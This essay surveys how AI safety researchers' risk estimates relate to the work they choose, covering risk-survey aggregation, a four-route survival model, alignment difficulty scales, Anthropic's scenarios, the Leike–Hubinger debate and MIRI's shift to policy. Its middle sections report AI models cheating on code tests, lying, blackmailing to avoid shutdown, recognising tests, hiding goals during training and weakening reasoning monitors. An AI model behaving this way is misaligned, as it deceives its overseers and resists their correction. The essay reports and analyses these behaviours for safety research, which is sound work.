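The same calculation shows how much it could be worth to learn which scenario is true before choosing a project. Dana would do A in the middle scenario and B in the hard one, raising her expected gain from 1.5 points to about 2.15. Eli's would rise only from about 1.5 to 1.7, even though he is the one split between extreme scenarios. Eli gains less from the information because he was giving up less by committing to one project without it.

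### Objections to the spread

Bates's headline risk figure of 1.6% is too low to use for decisions because it is a geometric mean, which gives very low results a lot of influence. One commenter pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated cases had a risk above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35% ≈ 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6%. The ordinary average of the simulations, which is the right number for a bet, was about 9.6%.

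A more serious problem is that the method mixes different people's answers. Suppose one respondent gives 10% for every step and another gives 99%. The first person's overall risk is one in a million and the second person's is 94%, so someone who trusts them equally should estimate 47%. Choosing between their answers at random for each step gives an average of only 2.6%, and 89% of the results are below 1%. Most of those low results combine the optimist's view of some steps with the pessimist's view of others, which neither person believes. Bates replied that the answers in the survey were only weakly correlated. Even so, keeping each person's answers together raised the average from 9.6% to 17.3%.

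The spread is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When Bates removed the top and bottom tenth of answers to each question, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%, although low-risk cases remained common. Other commenters objected to the six-step structure. If survival instead requires a series of things to go right, the same arithmetic makes high-risk cases common.

The choice of research also depends on whether anyone can influence how hard it will be to build an aligned AI. Suppose a quarter of respondents think it will be trivial and the rest think it will be nearly impossible. They may disagree about a fixed technical fact, or about whether only careful, well-funded companies will be able to build AGI, which is something governance researchers could influence. A funder who mistakes the second kind of disagreement for the first will undervalue governance work.

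### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, divide the future by how humanity survives. They describe four ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
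- Oversight: powerful AI with dangerous goals arrives, but people can reliably detect it and switch it off.

Doom occurs only if all four fail. Doom here means extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The period is a few thousand years, much longer than in most estimates.

They calculate P(doom) by multiplying the chance that there is no technical plateau by the chance that a ban fails if there is no plateau, and so on through all four ways of avoiding catastrophe. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of success, if the earlier ones have failed, has a P(doom) of 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance of success, P(doom) is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. Differences about each step therefore compound into much larger differences in the total.

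The method also shows how people with the same P(doom) can disagree about what to do. One example in the paper is an "alignment fan" whose P(doom) is 21.6%. Someone with the same figures, except that those for alignment and a ban are switched, would have the same P(doom) but count on a ban instead.

| | Counts on alignment | Counts on a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a technical plateau | 10% | 10% |
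| Chance of a ban, if there is no technical plateau | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of alignment, if both plateaus fail | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of oversight, if all the others fail | 40% | 40% |
| P(doom) | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Points off P(doom) if a ban becomes ten points likelier | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Points off P(doom) if alignment becomes ten points likelier | 4.3 | 2.7 |

Raising the chance of success by ten percentage points lowers P(doom) most where success is already most likely, because it removes a larger share of the remaining chance of failure. If those ten points take the same effort in each case, the person who counts on alignment should therefore prefer alignment research, and the person who counts on a ban should prefer campaigning for one. If both raised their estimate of the chance of a technical plateau to 80%, their P(doom) would fall to 4.8%, but neither would have a reason to change projects.

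In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues suggest that anyone choosing a safety strategy should look at P(doom) conditional on that strategy, not at the overall estimate.

### Whether the four call for different work

Cappelen and colleagues think each way of surviving calls for its own response. If there is a technical plateau, safety researchers can concentrate on lesser harms such as misinformation. Alignment calls for technical research, but perhaps also for giving AI systems rights, so that they have less reason to fight us, and for investing in space to reduce competition for resources. Oversight calls for better tools to detect and disable dangerous systems.

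Their most surprising advice is that people who hope for a ban on AI research should work on "accident leveraging", which means making it more likely that an accident leads to a ban. They imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed and development continues. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned the research in time. People who hope for a ban may also have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for accidents over licensing rules that prevent them.

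Work on a ban seems to conflict with work on oversight, which aims to prevent accidents. Cappelen and colleagues later clarified that they don't support causing accidents or allowing them to happen, only preparing to use them. Most of the conflict then disappears, because a lobbyist could have a draft treaty ready while engineers do everything possible to ensure that nobody needs it. Some conflict remains in the choice between liability and licensing. As the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh objects, a regulator who keeps the rules loose in the hope of a useful accident is treating the victims as a mere means to help others.

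Alignment and oversight overlap more than the list suggests. Grossi (2025) notes in *What are the odds?* that the best way to control powerful AI may be to use other AI, which only helps if people can trust it. Suppose half of all methods of oversight depend on aligned AI. If alignment fails, those methods fail too, and the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%. P(doom) then rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a third of the methods depend on aligned AI and another third on a ban, it rises to 10.4%. The formula is still correct because it already uses the chance that oversight works once the others have failed, but people who fill it in should probably choose a lower number for that chance.

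The philosopher Leonard Dung adds that aligned AI systems might restrain misaligned ones. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth way to survive and link it to research on "scalable oversight", which studies how weaker, trusted AI systems can supervise stronger ones. A researcher can work on scalable oversight without deciding whether alignment or oversight is more likely to succeed.

Some responses to AI risk interfere with each other. An AI that expects people to monitor it and shut it down has more reason to resist them than one they treat as a partner. A failed ban could also do harm. In Grossi's example, a frightening accident leads governments to cut off research funding, but powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself. People then have to control it with outdated methods. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where research lost funding after accidents, arguably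 leaving the world with older, less safe reactors. If one team's campaign for a ban makes another team's oversight work less useful, a funder has to value the two projects together instead of adding up their separate values.

Vredenburgh's main criticism is that a single success may not be enough. AI could gradually weaken the institutions people depend on, much as banks ran down their reserves for years before a financial crisis. A technical plateau wouldn't help if widely used, ordinary AI was already causing the damage. An accident might not lead to a ban either, because a weakening system can absorb small shocks until it is close to collapse. She proposes testing how well whole systems would cope with a shock, as central banks now do with stress tests. None of the four responses includes that work. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI able to cause extinction over hundreds of years would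 count as extremely powerful, so this scenario wouldn't be a technical plateau. Their reply preserves the formula, but it also makes a technical plateau less likely, so people who expect a plateau have less reason to relax.

The individual probabilities are also disputed. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) denies that Cappelen and colleagues' paper gives good reason to expect destructive conflict with powerful AI, since states, for example, also have conflicting goals but rarely destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues answer that states deter each other because they are roughly matched, while people may be unable to deter a superintelligence. Readers who side with Svarc should give alignment a higher chance, which lowers P(doom) and changes which of the four they count on.

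### How hard alignment is

Chris Olah of Anthropic has proposed a scale of how difficult alignment might be, running from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Stephen Cook posed it in 1971, and it was still unsolved in early 2026. Anthropic had already described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger thinks the evidence doesn't rule out a problem as hard as the Apollo programme.

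The levels on the scale call for different research. If alignment is like the steam engine, engineers can fix faults as they appear. If it is like the Apollo program, it needs far more money and people. If it is like P versus NP, hiring thousands of engineers might achieve little without a new idea, and the case for stopping AI development until someone has that idea becomes much stronger.

In early 2026, a writer on LessWrong tried to place alignment on the scale by comparing person-years of work, using AI models for most of the estimates. Making steam engines reasonably safe took an estimated 15,000 to 30,000 person-years between about 1700 and 1900. Rocketry took about 3.5 million up to the end of the Apollo programme. AI safety had taken between 3,600 and 27,000 since 2001, with a central estimate of about 10,000.

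The writer then asked how far the older projects had got after the same amount of work. On the lowest count, steam safety was at about its 1870 level, when engineers had the safety valve and much of the necessary physics but at least three-quarters of the work remained. On the highest count, it was nearly finished or already done. Rocketry was between its 1945 level, when V-2 rockets could fly 200 miles, and its 1954 level, when a Moon landing still seemed decades away. Alignment looked less advanced than steam safety but more advanced than rocketry, so the writer concluded that it was probably harder than the steam engine and easier than Apollo, unless it needed a fundamentally new idea.

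The conclusion depends less on the person-years than it seems to, because it also relies on the writer's own judgement that alignment is 10% to 20% done. Combined with the range for work so far, that judgement implies a total of 18,000 to 270,000 person-years. The low end is no more than the steam engine took, and the high end is about a thirteenth of the rocketry total. Someone who thinks alignment is 1% done would get up to 2.7 million person-years from the same data, not far short of Apollo. The comparison is also uneven, because it counts only safety work for steam engines but all the work on rockets. One commenter added that a researcher today gets more done in a year than one in the nineteenth century did.

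P versus NP had taken only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years, less than steam safety. It is hard because few people can contribute and nobody knows which approach will work. The upper part of Olah's scale therefore measures something other than the amount of labour. For someone choosing a project, it may be more useful to ask whether extra people would speed up the work than how many person-years are left. The LessWrong writer thinks extra people would, and recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time.

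Even an easy problem can be dangerous if there is only one chance to solve it. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes and reportedly crashed it into a wall. Cugnot could try again, but people might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence. The post describes a big risk of extinction if methods that easily align weaker systems fail on a superintelligence. Even if the methods do carry over, its guess is a 10% chance that misaligned AI causes extinction. Several readers replied that Olah's steam-engine level already assumes that developers can learn from weaker systems before building a superintelligence.

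This disagreement affects which projects are worth doing. In Dana and Eli's easy scenario, where the risk is 2%, adding 0.1 to the log-odds of survival raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points. If the risk there is 10%, the gain is 0.9 points. Since Eli gives that scenario a 45% chance, the project would then add about 0.4 points overall by Eli's estimate, more than project A but much less than B.

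## What optimists and pessimists work on

In its *Core views* of March 2023, Anthropic explained what it would do in optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. It gave none of them a probability because it found even the near future of AI hard to predict.

In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, two safety techniques from 2023 are already largely good enough. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The second is Constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the judging, using written principles. If these suffice, a catastrophic safety failure is unlikely whatever Anthropic does, so the company might turn to helping governments with other problems, such as automation and shifts of power between countries.

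In the intermediate scenario, AI could well cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would identify the dangers, then find safe ways to train powerful systems and persuade others to train theirs the same way. If the problem was at the easier end of this range, refining methods like Constitutional AI might be enough. At the harder end, the company's best hope was interpretability research.

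In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic would then collect evidence that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe, and try to get the world's institutions to stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

Anthropic expected safety research to have the most effect in the intermediate scenario, which agrees with the log-odds curve. Based on the curve alone, a company would have little reason to prepare for the extremes, but Anthropic planned for them too because much of the same work is useful in all three scenarios. For example, tests that show a model is safe in the optimistic scenario could help convince governments in the pessimistic one that AI development has to stop, so researchers can start building these tests without knowing which scenario is real.

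Anthropic warned that the tests might give the same result in different scenarios, which would make them less useful. A model that passes very hard tests could be safe, or it could be good at pretending to be safe. The most pessimistic scenarios may therefore look like optimistic ones until AI is very powerful. Anthropic hoped that interpretability would reveal the difference. It said it should act as though a pessimistic scenario might be real until it had enough evidence to rule that out.

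### Two colleagues and the same models

Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers have since published their own views on how hard alignment looks. Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests the company's alignment methods, wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025. Two months later Jan Leike, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, in effect replied with an essay subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". Neither essay is an official company position, and the two researchers agree on more than the essays' titles suggest.

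Leike had been worried early in 2025, when AI companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Some alignment researchers had long feared that this would produce agents that had their own goals and would learn to deceive people. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike recalls that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on the tests meant to check its code, that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and that most such models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He wrote a nervous internal memo, which he now thinks has aged badly.

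He changed his mind mainly because of automated audits, which involve three AI models. An auditor model receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or an AI that faces shutdown unless it harms people. The auditor tries to get a second model, the target, to misbehave. A third model reads the transcript and judges the target's behaviour.

On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released in May. Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.5. The fixes were often simple. To stop blackmail and similar behaviour, Anthropic added example answers and practice scenarios to the training, and the rate has been essentially zero since Sonnet 4.5. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

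One objection is that models may have learned to recognise tests and behave well only then. Leike's team found a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and removed it. The finished model was much less aware of tests and much less misaligned. If the good behaviour had depended mostly on recognising tests, a model worse at recognising them should have behaved worse in them. Leike concludes that test-awareness explains only a small part of the progress, at least for Anthropic's models.

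Hubinger accepts most of this. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he says he would probably trust the values that Claude 3 Opus would arrive at after ideal reflection over those of an average person. But he worries that researchers have met only the easy versions of the problem. People can still read a model's work and tell whether it is good. When a model has bad intentions, it usually writes them in its visible reasoning, and researchers can provoke the bad behaviour with made-up scenarios.

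At the start of 2024, Hubinger estimated the probability that each of three causes of misalignment would be catastrophic. In his essay, he discusses all three again but changes only one estimate.

| Possible cause | Early 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict huge amounts of text is enough to make a model misaligned | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character the model has learned to imitate | 10–15% | No new figure; seen so far only in forms that are easy to detect |
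| Reinforcement learning on long, real-world tasks creates an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | No new figure; still the most worrying, and hardly seen yet |

The second cause could become harder to detect as models improve. A model trained on human writing can imitate many characters, and reinforcement learning favours those that do well at the training tasks. A weak model does best by imitating characters like the AIs in fiction, and the villains among them tend to be obvious. A stronger model may do better by acting as it predicts a real superintelligence would. If that character is misaligned, it could hide its misalignment far more skilfully than a fictional villain.

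The third cause is training for long tasks, such as running a business for years, which AI companies have a financial reason to pursue. This training rewards gathering resources and influence. It may also produce a model with long-term goals of its own, which then has a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changes those goals. If it does, training that rewards only results can't correct it, because its results are already good. Companies had done little of this training by late 2025, but Hubinger thought they were clearly moving towards it.

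If we take the middle of each range and treat the causes as independent, which they probably aren't, the chance that at least one is catastrophic was roughly 37% in early 2024. Lowering only the first cause to 3% reduces the total to 34%, a small drop because the good news concerned the cause that Hubinger had always thought least likely. If the third cause also fell to 3%, the total would be about 18%. A researcher would therefore learn more about the remaining danger by studying training on long tasks than by confirming again that learning from text is safe.

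Leike's audits are only weak evidence that alignment is easy, because good results are likely whether it is easy or hard, while people can still check what models do. Suppose that audit scores had a 90% chance of improving as much as they did if alignment is easy, and a 70% chance if it is hard. Someone who began at even odds should then put the chance that alignment is easy at only 56%. The audits are stronger evidence against Leike's specific fear in early 2025 that more reinforcement learning would quickly make models deceptive in ways nobody could fix, since the scores should then have got worse.

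Leike writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because models aren't yet superhuman, and that aligning a superintelligence remains unsolved. Progress in alignment also doesn't protect against people who want a dangerous model. Leike points out that if simple training makes a model behave well, equally simple training can make it behave badly, so an evil version of Claude would be "pretty easy" to make.

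### Automating the work

Leike thinks researchers need to build a model that does alignment research as well as they do, and that they can trust to do it, but don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. Researchers could check the model's work, since alignment is their own field. If people can work out how to align a superintelligence, a model as good as they are at alignment research should be able to as well.

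He thinks such a model is close. By the end of 2025, Claude was writing nearly all of his team's research code, running routine experiments and doing most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll that November, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

The main obstacle is what Leike calls "fuzzy" tasks, such as choosing which research question to pursue, where nobody can easily say whether an answer is good. Anthropic's researchers spent a good part of 2025 trying to train models on hard fuzzy tasks, made little progress and don't really know why. Leike suggests that models could learn from examples of good research judgement, try many ideas so that people need only look at the best results, or concentrate on problems with a measurable score. In research on supervising strong models with weak ones, for instance, the score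 is the share of the gap between poor and ideal supervision that a new method closes.

Hubinger calls automating alignment research "a very good plan" but wants people to work on the hard problems now as well. He expects that models will still need a lot of human help when those problems arise. Making the automated researcher trustworthy may require solving some of them. People who have never tried the hard problems won't know what to ask of an automated researcher, or how well it is doing. And if companies are racing each other, there may not be time to leave everything to the end.

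The table compares the work the two essays favour. "Control" means limiting the damage a misaligned model could do. "Model organisms" are models that researchers deliberately misalign in a known way to test methods of detecting and correcting misalignment.

| Work | Leike | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| Automated alignment research | The main goal | An important goal, provided it is aimed at the hard problems |
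| Scalable oversight | A good candidate for automation, because researchers can measure progress | Necessary once people can't judge a model's work |
| Control | A good candidate for automation, for the same reason | A second line of defence that buys time |
| Fixing bad behaviour in current models | Working well, and must continue | Necessary, but he doesn't expect it to fail |
| Interpretability | Used to estimate the effect of test-awareness | A way to check models whose behaviour no longer gives them away |
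| Model organisms | Not among his proposals | His next big priority, especially for training on long tasks |

Hubinger also wants research on predicting how a model will behave in situations unlike those it was trained on, on training models to report their intentions honestly, and on giving models a good character that survives further training. He expects people to lose the ability to check results, so he wants a training process they can trust to work the first time.

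Much of the disagreement is about whether a model can be a trustworthy alignment researcher before anyone has solved the hard problems. If it can, Leike's order of work makes sense, but if the model already has the hidden flaws that Hubinger fears, nobody can rely on its solution. This question is narrower than P(doom), which Leike's essay doesn't estimate. Somebody who expected misuse to kill everyone could still take either side.

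A reader of Leike's essay raised a different problem. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, but copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Those mistakes could enter at any point in the research, since a model makes small judgements whenever it arranges code or chooses which results to plot. Leike suggests, among other things, having models repeat the most interesting experiments many times. That would catch results due to chance, but probably not errors that every copy shares.

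### Positions from inside the field in 2026

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who teaches a course on AI safety, shares Leike's view that models are becoming better aligned. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Barak, 2026), he writes that alignment is still improving even though people can no longer reliably supervise everything models do. He adds that models don't seem to collude much so far, which means that one model can monitor another.

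But he thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the growing stakes. He disagrees with those who would wait for an automated researcher to solve the problem, because companies will meanwhile use AI for increasingly important work, including AI research. He thinks researchers need to find ways of turning more computing power into honesty, better monitoring and obedience to what people intend, and that this will take many rounds of experiments rather than a single clever idea. In his own research, he tries to make alignment improve faster.

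Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has more faith in automation but is also more alarmed. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that no AI company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep developing AI at full speed for much longer. He wants an automated AI researcher to work on alignment alongside people. He writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics with more effort, but that it considers automating AI research and alignment research more urgent.

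He also reports that one of OpenAI's main safety tools is getting weaker. Modern models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI monitors this reasoning for bad intentions. It tries not to reward or punish what a model writes there, so that the model has no direct reason to hide anything. This now works less well for several reasons:

- Models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise.
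- They are better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can do more without writing anything down.

Pachocki hopes to repair the method, perhaps by combining it with monitoring of the model's internals. His report is still evidence for Hubinger's side, because visible reasoning helped make misaligned models easy to catch in 2025. Leike's plan also depends on people being able to follow what an automated researcher is doing.

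OpenAI's figures on its own use of AI suggest that the automated researcher did not yet exist. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the work that researchers handed over. Models may have been poor at planning, or researchers may have preferred to do it themselves, but either way people were still doing the part that Leike expected to be hardest to automate.

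Barak and Pachocki both think alignment is improving, but not fast enough. They disagree about slowing AI development. Pachocki hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards, and wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. Barak thinks society's lack of preparation may be the best argument for a pause, but he doesn't think a pause is feasible and doubts governments would use the time well. They seem to disagree more about what governments and companies can do than about how dangerous AI is.

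### How MIRI left technical research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose president is Soares, is the best-documented case of pessimists changing their work. Yudkowsky founded it with two others in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. He decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on Agent Foundations, a search for the basic theory of how intelligent agents reason and choose, and in 2017 it moved its main effort to research that involved more engineering. By the end of 2020, Soares had concluded that the newer research had "largely failed".

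MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, written by its chief executive Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI's main goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments weren't ready for that, they could at least prepare the laws and technology needed to shut down a dangerous project later. MIRI intended its public communication to build support for both.

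Bourgon's account suggests that a rise in P(doom) did not cause MIRI's switch. In late 2021, Yudkowsky had called the situation "incredibly grim" and could see no way out through hard work alone, but MIRI was still looking mainly for technical solutions. When it changed course in 2023, the situation looked "a little less bleak" than a year before.

MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-4 was more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also discovered that people would listen. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt was the most-read page on *Time*'s website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking everyone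 for their P(doom). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* gives the same two reasons, citing less hope of solving alignment in time and relatively more hope of international agreements.

An organisation can switch from research to campaigning with hardly any change in its P(doom). Suppose, as an invented example, that it puts P(doom) at 97% and thinks a year of its research would add 0.10 to the log-odds of survival, and a year of campaigning 0.02. Research would then raise the chance of survival by about 0.3 percentage points, and campaigning by about 0.06. Later it puts P(doom) at 95%, but now thinks research would add only 0.03 to the log-odds and campaigning 0.15. Research would now raise the chance of survival by about 0.14 points, and campaigning by about 0.7. Campaigning would be five times as valuable as research even if P(doom) had stayed at 97%.

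One conditional estimate does matter to MIRI's strategy. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% if governments don't respond aggressively in the near term. A halt to AI development would be enormously costly, and few people would campaign for one if they expected things to go well without it. In the discussion under the strategy update, one defender of MIRI's position said he would be much less keen on government intervention if he thought researchers might solve alignment in time. The estimate explains why MIRI thinks a halt is necessary, but MIRI began to think that campaigning for one might work because of its experience in 2023.

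People at MIRI drew different conclusions from the same situation. Lisa Thiergart, who helped with the strategy update, added a dissenting note. She agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term but thought research was its greater strength. She expected more from persuading government advisers and the leaders of AI companies with solid technical arguments than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years. She also wanted MIRI to work on how regulators could measure safety.

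Another critic thought MIRI was giving up on theory too early. By this critic's count, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, before Einstein showed they didn't need it. If alignment researchers are stuck for a similar reason, a few more people with different assumptions could suddenly make progress. This argument about tractability could persuade someone with a very high P(doom) to stay in technical research.

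MIRI has since moved most of its work from technical alignment to outreach and governance. It spent much of 2025 promoting Yudkowsky and Soares's book. MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal describes a communications team of about seven people and a governance team that has drafted an international agreement and studies how countries could monitor AI chips. MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, now largely on governance. Only "a small amount" of technical alignment work remains. In mid-2026, MIRI also announced a news channel called AI StopWatch, which covers jobs and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hopes it will reach people who don't yet worry about extinction.

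It is unclear whether campaigning has been as tractable as MIRI hoped. Members of Congress have told its staff that the book influenced their thinking, but MIRI says it remains to be seen how much of this will lead to action. Its fundraiser raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million.

### Similar outlooks, different jobs

MIRI's Agent Foundations team left in June 2024 to continue, as independent researchers, the work that MIRI had moved away from. In 2026 one of them, Scott Garrabrant, joined a new team doing the same kind of theory at Resolution, a large nonprofit for alignment research. In the team's announcement, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen says he thinks most safety research, including his own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. He considers work to delay it generally more important than technical research, but he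 also sees value in making gradual progress on the theory and finds the questions interesting.

Geoffrey Irving is Resolution's chief scientist and previously held the same post at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In Irving (2026), *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He says the figure isn't precise and reflects how many basic disagreements about AI remain open. He thinks AI development should be paused now. Yet he has started an organisation that does technical research and relies heavily on automating that research, as Leike also wants to do.

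Resolution says it chose its research based on what others are neglecting. Its founders believe that safety researchers at AI companies have concentrated on too few approaches, nearly all experimental. Experiments can show that a model behaves well in the situations tested. Resolution wants reasons to expect that it will also behave well in situations nobody can test, so it combines experiments with mathematical theory. The founders expect that many of their approaches could fail and hope that one will succeed. They also think theory makes automation safer, because a proof gives people another way to catch a model's mistakes. If they find only obstacles, they plan to warn people, which they think they can do more forcefully from outside the companies. In 2023 Anthropic had planned to give the same kind of warning from the inside.

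Other researchers have changed their outlook, some without a matching change in their work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports two cases from the winter of 2025–26. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He was still in that job when the article appeared. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

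Garriga-Alonso's reasons are more about the value of extra work than the size of the risk. He thinks AI improves smoothly and no single new model will be powerful enough to take over, so companies can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. If he is right, current methods will be enough, and another speculative project adds nothing. Someone could agree with him and still have a high P(doom) because of terrorism or war. That person would have good reason to leave alignment research, but not to leave AI safety.

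Some people who are optimistic about the technical problem push for regulation instead of doing technical work or leaving the field. Transformer quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it unless regulation forces them to. He estimates that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to reduce the risk to the level people accept from nuclear reactors. Russell agrees with MIRI that governments must act, although MIRI thinks nobody is close to knowing how to align a superintelligence.

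The table lists each person's published estimate and what they work on. Soares's estimate comes from Gioino (2026), *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, and the estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes from Transformer.

| Person | Stated estimate | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | Better than even odds that humanity has less than ten years left | Campaigning for an international halt |
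| Irving | About 50% that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone | Technical alignment research, while calling for a pause |
| Amodei | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Running an AI company |
| Hubinger | More than 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade | Testing alignment methods at the same company |
| Dalrymple | 5–8% for human extinction caused by AI | Directing a publicly funded research programme |

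These figures cover different outcomes and periods, so they don't form a proper ranking, but nobody could infer the right-hand column from the middle one. Irving's estimate is not obviously lower than Soares's, yet Irving does technical research and Soares has largely stopped doing it. Both want to halt development of the kind of system Amodei is building.

A change in timelines can affect what people recommend much more directly. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, November 2026) argues that superintelligence might well arrive by early 2028, and that in many scenarios only a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months would prevent a catastrophe. Nikola Jurkovic therefore advises most people in non-technical safety work to drop projects that will take longer than that, and instead to press AI companies to slow down or lobby for a law or executive order in California. He recommends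 that technical researchers outside the companies measure how far AI research has been automated and investigate dangerous incidents, to provide evidence that could support a pause. He still wants some people to work on alignment in case there is no pause.

A few well-known examples can't show how closely researchers' outlook is related to their choice of work across the field, and where the two are related, it isn't clear which causes which. Someone may join an AI company because they are optimistic about alignment, or become optimistic after working there among people who are. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to ask the same researchers over several years what they were working on and how likely they thought one clearly defined catastrophe was. It should also ask how much they expected their own project to help, since that expectation seems to have changed when MIRI and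 Garriga-Alonso gave up their technical work.

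## Whether to work on the scenarios in which success is possible

A losing card player may have only one way left to win, such as drawing an ace. The player should then act as if the next card will be an ace, because if it isn't, the choice makes no difference. Card players call this "playing to your outs". Some people in AI safety choose projects the same way, by assuming their work can change the outcome and ignoring scenarios where humanity is safe or doomed whatever they do. A LessWrong commenter argued in 2026 that people should put most of their energy into preparing for unlikely scenarios in which humanity gets lucky, perhaps because governments suddenly become willing to slow AI down.

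This rule can lead an optimist and a pessimist to the same project. Suppose there are three scenarios. Humanity survives one of them and dies in another, whatever researchers do. In the third, which we can call open, the risk is 50%. The researchers who put P(doom) at 5% and 90% might then hold these views:

| Scenario | Risk | Probability if P(doom) is 5% | Probability if P(doom) is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
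| Safe regardless | 0% | 92% | 7% |
| Open | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| Doomed regardless | 100% | 2% | 87% |

A project that adds 0.1 to the log-odds of survival in the open scenario raises the chance of survival there by 2.5 percentage points. Both researchers give that scenario a probability of 0.06, so by either's estimate the project raises the overall chance of survival by 0.06 × 2.5 = 0.15 points, even though one researcher's probability of catastrophe is eighteen times the other's.

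### When the rule works

Ignoring the scenarios where a project does nothing can't change its expected value, because they add zero to the sum. If W stands for the scenarios where the project does change the outcome, then

value = (probability of W) × (average gain within W)

If two projects help in the same scenarios, a researcher can choose between them by asking only which would help more in those scenarios, because their probability affects both projects equally. The probabilities matter when the projects help in different scenarios. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments sign a treaty. One project would add 3 percentage points to the chance of survival if they sign, and another would add 1 point if they don't. The expected gain is 0.3 points for the first project and 0.9 for the second, so a researcher who assumed there would be a treaty would pick the wrong one.

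The optimist and the pessimist also have to agree about what the open scenario is like. The optimist may think the outcome is open only if things go worse than expected, for example if today's alignment methods stop working. The pessimist may think it is open only if things go better than expected, such as governments agreeing to a pause. They would then prepare for different surprises and choose different projects, even if both followed the rule.

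### Where probability is cheapest

A reader of Anthropic's *Core views* asked how likely its optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios were. An Anthropic employee answered that opinions inside the company averaged out to roughly equal odds, with little evidence either way. The employee called a 33% chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying", but said the company was putting more of its research into the easier scenarios.

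The main reason for working on scenarios in which success is possible was that the chance of success seemed easier to raise in them. The employee gave the example of work that might raise the chance of things going well from 20% to 30%. The same increase in log-odds, 0.54, would raise a 1% chance only to 1.7%. The gap is wider if research is also harder to do in a nearly hopeless scenario.

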